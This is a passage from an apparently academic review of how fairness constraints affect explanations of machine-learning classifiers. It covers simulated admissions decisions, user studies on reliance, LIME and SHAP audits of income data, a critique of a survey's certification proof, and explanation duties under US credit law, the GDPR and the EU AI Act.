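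Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues used explanation methods to rank ordinary and debiased models by their average reliance on sensitive words. No method identified the fairest models as consistently as measuring individual unfairness on validation data. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how attributions behave, so the same attribution can mean different things in two models. If so, lower reliance on sensitive words after a fairness constraint is weak evidence that the model has become fairer, even though predictions that rely more on those words do tend to be less fair within a single model.

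## Effects on human decisions, audits and legal duties

A gap in explanation quality does the most harm if it changes what people do with a classifier's advice. To estimate this effect, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. The officer does not know applicants' sex and admits those who seem likely to pass.

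### A simulated admissions officer

The simulation depends on four probabilities that the officer makes the correct decision:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Classifier is wrong | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with the help of LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues chose the other two figures themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation can make a user doubt a correct prediction but can also alert the user to a wrong one.

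They kept average fidelity at 85% and varied how far the worse-served sex fell below that average, from 0 to 15 points. As this gap widened, so did the difference in the officer's accuracy between men and women. The four probabilities show how large the difference can be. If the classifier is right about a share a of applicants, and a share f of applicants get a good explanation, the officer's accuracy is

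a × (0.90 + 0.0281f) + (1 − a) × (0.68 − 0.0303f).

If the classifier is 95% accurate, raising fidelity by ten percentage points raises the officer's accuracy by only 0.25 points. With equal numbers of men and women, the widest gap in fidelity would be 100% for one sex and 70% for the other. The officer's accuracy would then differ by about 0.8 points between the sexes.

Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that, among 60,000 applicants a year, unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions. But average fidelity stays constant in their simulation, so if the classifier is equally accurate for both sexes, fewer mistakes about one sex would roughly offset the extra mistakes about the other.

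By the same formula, one extra point of classifier accuracy helps the officer as much as about 11 points of fidelity. For the constrained bar-exam network, the decision tree's fidelity differed by an average of only 0.8 points between racial groups, which would change the officer's accuracy by about 0.02 points. The network's own accuracy differed by 6.0 points, which would change the officer's accuracy by about 1.6 points. A constraint that narrows a fidelity gap may therefore do little to improve human decisions if the classifier still makes more mistakes about some groups.

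Experiments with real users give mixed support for the simulation's main assumption, that explanations affect decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations made people rely more on an AI, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people given these explanations were less accurate than people working without AI. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. If explanations don't affect reliance, a fidelity gap can't affect decisions by changing reliance.

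### Fairer decisions or only an impression of fairness

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked participants to identify people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI's recommendations. The explanations changed how fair participants thought the AI was, and those who thought it fairer tended to follow its recommendations more. But the explanations did not help participants distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

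Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* found that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant words, but those overrides were no more accurate. Explanations that seemed relevant to the task led people to accept errors that matched gender stereotypes.

Fairness constraints could make people too willing to accept a model's decisions. When Brandl and colleagues neutralised gendered words in biographies, for example, the explanations for female nurses looked more relevant to the task. People would probably override such a model less often, which is desirable if the constraint has removed the stereotyped errors but harmful if it has only removed the words that made people suspicious.

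In an earlier paper, *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) predicted that an undeserved impression of fairness would lead people to follow bad advice. They noted that previous studies had each tested only some of the steps from explanations to perceived fairness, reliance and error rates. A study that only asks participants how fair a system seems cannot show whether their decisions became fairer.

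In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants detect bias when the model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the biased predictions. Disclosing the bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected feature helped. A fairness constraint that moves weight from gender to a proxy, such as an applicant's subfield, could therefore make the remaining bias harder for users to see.

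Explanations can also make decisions less fair. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin had people bid in a simulated rental housing market. Participants' decisions were less fair across racial groups when the AI was more biased and when it provided explanations. When they later made decisions without the AI, their decisions were no longer significantly unfair. These results suggest that a fairness constraint could help by making the AI's advice less biased, even if it did not improve the explanations.

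Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, they measured the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates, and between Black and White candidates. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. The last row gives the differences calculated to occur by chance alone.

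| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The calculation assumes unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time, close to the average accuracy in all three conditions. When participants judge four men and four women, one extra mistake about a woman changes the gap by 25 percentage points. With more decisions, each mistake changes the gap less, so the gaps would have shrunk about as much even if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests there was one. They also used no real classifier. The advice was right half the time by design, and the charts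 came from a random number generator.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites two papers on how people respond to "debiased" AI, one of them about recommending college majors. However, no published experiment appears to have compared the decisions people make after seeing explanations of the same classifier with and without a fairness constraint.

### When explanations mislead an auditor

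An auditor who sees only explanations can judge a fairness-constrained model too favourably. Feature attributions do not list sex when the model infers it from proxies, and they do not show separate cut-offs for different groups.

The auditor can also judge the model too harshly. Separate cut-offs for each group may have equalised approval rates, but the attributions still add up to the old gap in scores. A surrogate's errors can suggest a gap that the classifier doesn't have. A model may also use sex to offset other features, as an adversarial network did when it lowered men's scores on the law-school data. An auditor who treats any reliance on sex as evidence of unequal outcomes would be wrong about that network, although its use of sex might still be illegal.

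*Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations reveal unequal decisions. The study trained random forests without fairness constraints to predict who earns over $50,000, using the standard income data and 2023 census surveys from California and Louisiana. The attribution columns show men's average attribution for sex minus women's, among people with a positive prediction.

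| Data | Demographic parity gap by sex | LIME difference | SHAP difference | Parity gap without sex as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard income data | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.152 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.129 |

The LIME results put the three datasets in the same order as the parity gap. SHAP's difference was also largest in Louisiana, but it was smallest on the standard income data, even though the parity gap there was wider than in California. For race, SHAP's difference was −0.092 on the standard data and 0.085 in Louisiana, although White people were more likely to get a positive prediction in both. An auditor can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the explanation method.

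Removing sex from the inputs narrowed the parity gap in all three datasets, but most of the gap remained on the standard income data. The attributions of correlated features, such as marital status, increased. Removing race narrowed the racial gap in California and Louisiana but slightly widened it on the standard data, from 0.099 to 0.102. An auditor who checked only that the protected feature had been removed would have missed the remaining gaps.

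Auditors can also miss a disparity if they average the absolute values of attributions. If sex adds 3 points to every man's score and subtracts 3 from every woman's, the average absolute attribution is 3 for both groups. Papanikou and colleagues found this pattern in LIME's attributions on the standard income data. The absolute averages were almost equal, but the signed averages showed that sex helped men and hurt women.

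The study also tested the quality of the explanations. Replacing the highest-ranked features with their average values lowered the predicted probability faster than replacing features in random order, so the rankings contained real information. But the study did not report this test by group, so some of the differences in attributions could still come from a gap in explanation quality.

These results may not hold for models with fairness constraints. In an unconstrained model, a feature that favours men usually contributes to a gap in decisions. Under a constraint, other features may cancel its effect. An auditor should therefore measure decisions directly and use explanations to investigate why a gap does or does not exist.

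Comparing the models with and without the constraint would help, because SHAP attributions are additive. If both models use the same baseline, the difference between their attributions shows how much each feature contributed to the constraint's correction. In the earlier example of a bank that scores income and savings, most of the correction came from income: the constraint removed the 3-point score gap between groups by reducing income's contribution to it by 2.4 points and savings' contribution by 0.6.

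Developers can also deliberately make explanations that mislead an auditor.

### Whether explanations can certify equal reasoning

In a May 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard offer a proof of their claim that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a decision process is fair. For any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, they claim, there is a fair model and an unfair model whose explanations have the same distribution. A clean audit could then come from either model.

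The argument assumes that the auditor cannot inspect the model's weights or training data, and that the cases the auditor examines do not reveal how the model treats real applicants. An auditor who draws a random sample of actual decisions and can verify that they came from the deployed model is in a stronger position. The claim is only that a model can pass an audit while treating groups differently, not that ordinary models often do.

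The survey's definition of fairness creates a further difficulty because it compares the explanations of people with the same task-relevant features. An auditor who has everyone's features, group and explanation can check directly whether a model meets the definition, apart from sampling error. If two models' explanations match for every person, both models pass or both fail. The survey's proof avoids this result only because the auditor examines different cases from the ones the definition covers.

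The survey also argues that the question is causal, because nobody can observe the same person as a member of another group. The question is causal if changing someone's sex would also have changed their income or career. But an auditor can test for direct use of sex without a causal model by changing only that input, as EDiff does.

Explanations that depend only on a model's outputs cannot distinguish two models that give the same output for every input, even if the models compute it differently. Such explanations also cannot guarantee anything about cases that nobody has examined.

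Some of the earlier work that the survey cites does not support its claims as described:

- It first credits Anders and colleagues (2020) with an impossibility result, then says that they only constructed specific examples, and later calls their result a proof again. Their paper, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, shows that explanations are vulnerable to manipulation, but it also proposes a change that makes them considerably more robust.
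- It cites Balagopalan and colleagues as evidence that models with identical predictions can judge groups by different criteria. They measured how well explanations match a classifier, which is a different question.
- It says that Begley and colleagues (2020) found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients. Papanikou and colleagues describe the same paper, *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, as a method for dividing a model's unfairness among its features, and this is what its abstract describes.

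The survey's account of why minorities get worse explanations relies heavily on the work of Begley and colleagues, but its argument about certification does not depend on the last two papers.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The rule makes no exception for complex models. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that they did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

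For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For Ana, these are debt (10 points below) and income (5 points below). Another is to compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose these applicants on average earn 48, owe 30 and have 8 years in the job. Ana matches them on debt and employment, so the only reason given would be income. Both explanations describe the same formula correctly.

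Regulation B requires lenders to give each refused applicant accurate reasons, but it does not require explanations of equal quality for each group. If a surrogate gives the wrong main reason to 5% of refused applicants in group A and 20% in group B, the lender risks a violation in each case. Raising group A's error rate to 20% would close the gap but only add to the possible violations. Because the duty covers refusals, it does not show whether the lender used different criteria to approve applicants from the two groups.

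The ban on discrimination covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including the information that applicants receive, so it would also apply to a lender that deliberately gave one racial group worse reasons. If the gap arose by accident because the lender used the same explanation method for everyone, an applicant would probably have to rely on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects.

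Disparate-impact liability in lending has been shrinking. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact. A lender's exposure under the Act therefore depends on which version of the regulation was in force when it made its decision. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

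Disparate treatment, meaning treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, is illegal under either version. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from using race or sex to evaluate creditworthiness, with limited exceptions such as special-purpose credit programmes. A model that adds points for one sex or uses separate cut-offs by race could therefore breach the Act even if approval rates were equal, and an applicant who would have been approved as a member of another group would still have a complaint.

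The law is less clear when a lender uses group membership only during training. The finished model applies one formula to everyone, but the lender chose that formula partly for its effect on each group. Deliberately using a proxy for race or sex can count as disparate treatment. It is unsettled whether using an ordinary fairness constraint also counts, so a lender that relies on its good intentions takes a legal risk.

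### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Popoola and Sheppard attribute the European right to an explanation to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice based the right on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The case involved a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

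The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the decision and challenge it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

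This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had already ruled in 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal.

The GDPR does not require equally good explanations for different groups either. But if a surrogate misrepresents the classifier, an explanation of the surrogate does not describe the principles actually applied, so a fidelity gap could leave more people in one group with inadequate explanations. Separate cut-offs raise a similar problem, because the attributions omit the lower cut-off that got Ana her loan.

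The Court's suggestion would expose a rule like this, because changing Ana's group would change the decision. In Papanikou and colleagues' experiments, such explanations often changed a woman's sex to obtain a high-income prediction. But they would not necessarily expose a proxy, because they might change the applicant's occupation instead.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even when a person makes the decision on the basis of the system's output. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86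 does not cover the many medical classifiers that are high-risk because they are medical devices rather than because of that list.

The Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. Article 86 depends on the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those provisions until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. If such a delay applies, it is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 in the meantime. The GDPR continues to protect borrowers, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to give them a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments from 20 November 2026. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

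Article 86 does not mention explanations of equal quality for different groups. A bank could also comply with it while using a group-dependent model, as long as it explained the model honestly. The model might still be illegal under the EU directives on equal treatment, which prohibit treating people less favourably in access to services because of race or sex, with exceptions for measures that compensate for disadvantages. Equal approval rates would not be a complete defence, because the legal test compares how one person is treated with how another in a similar situation is treated. An honest explanation could give the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.
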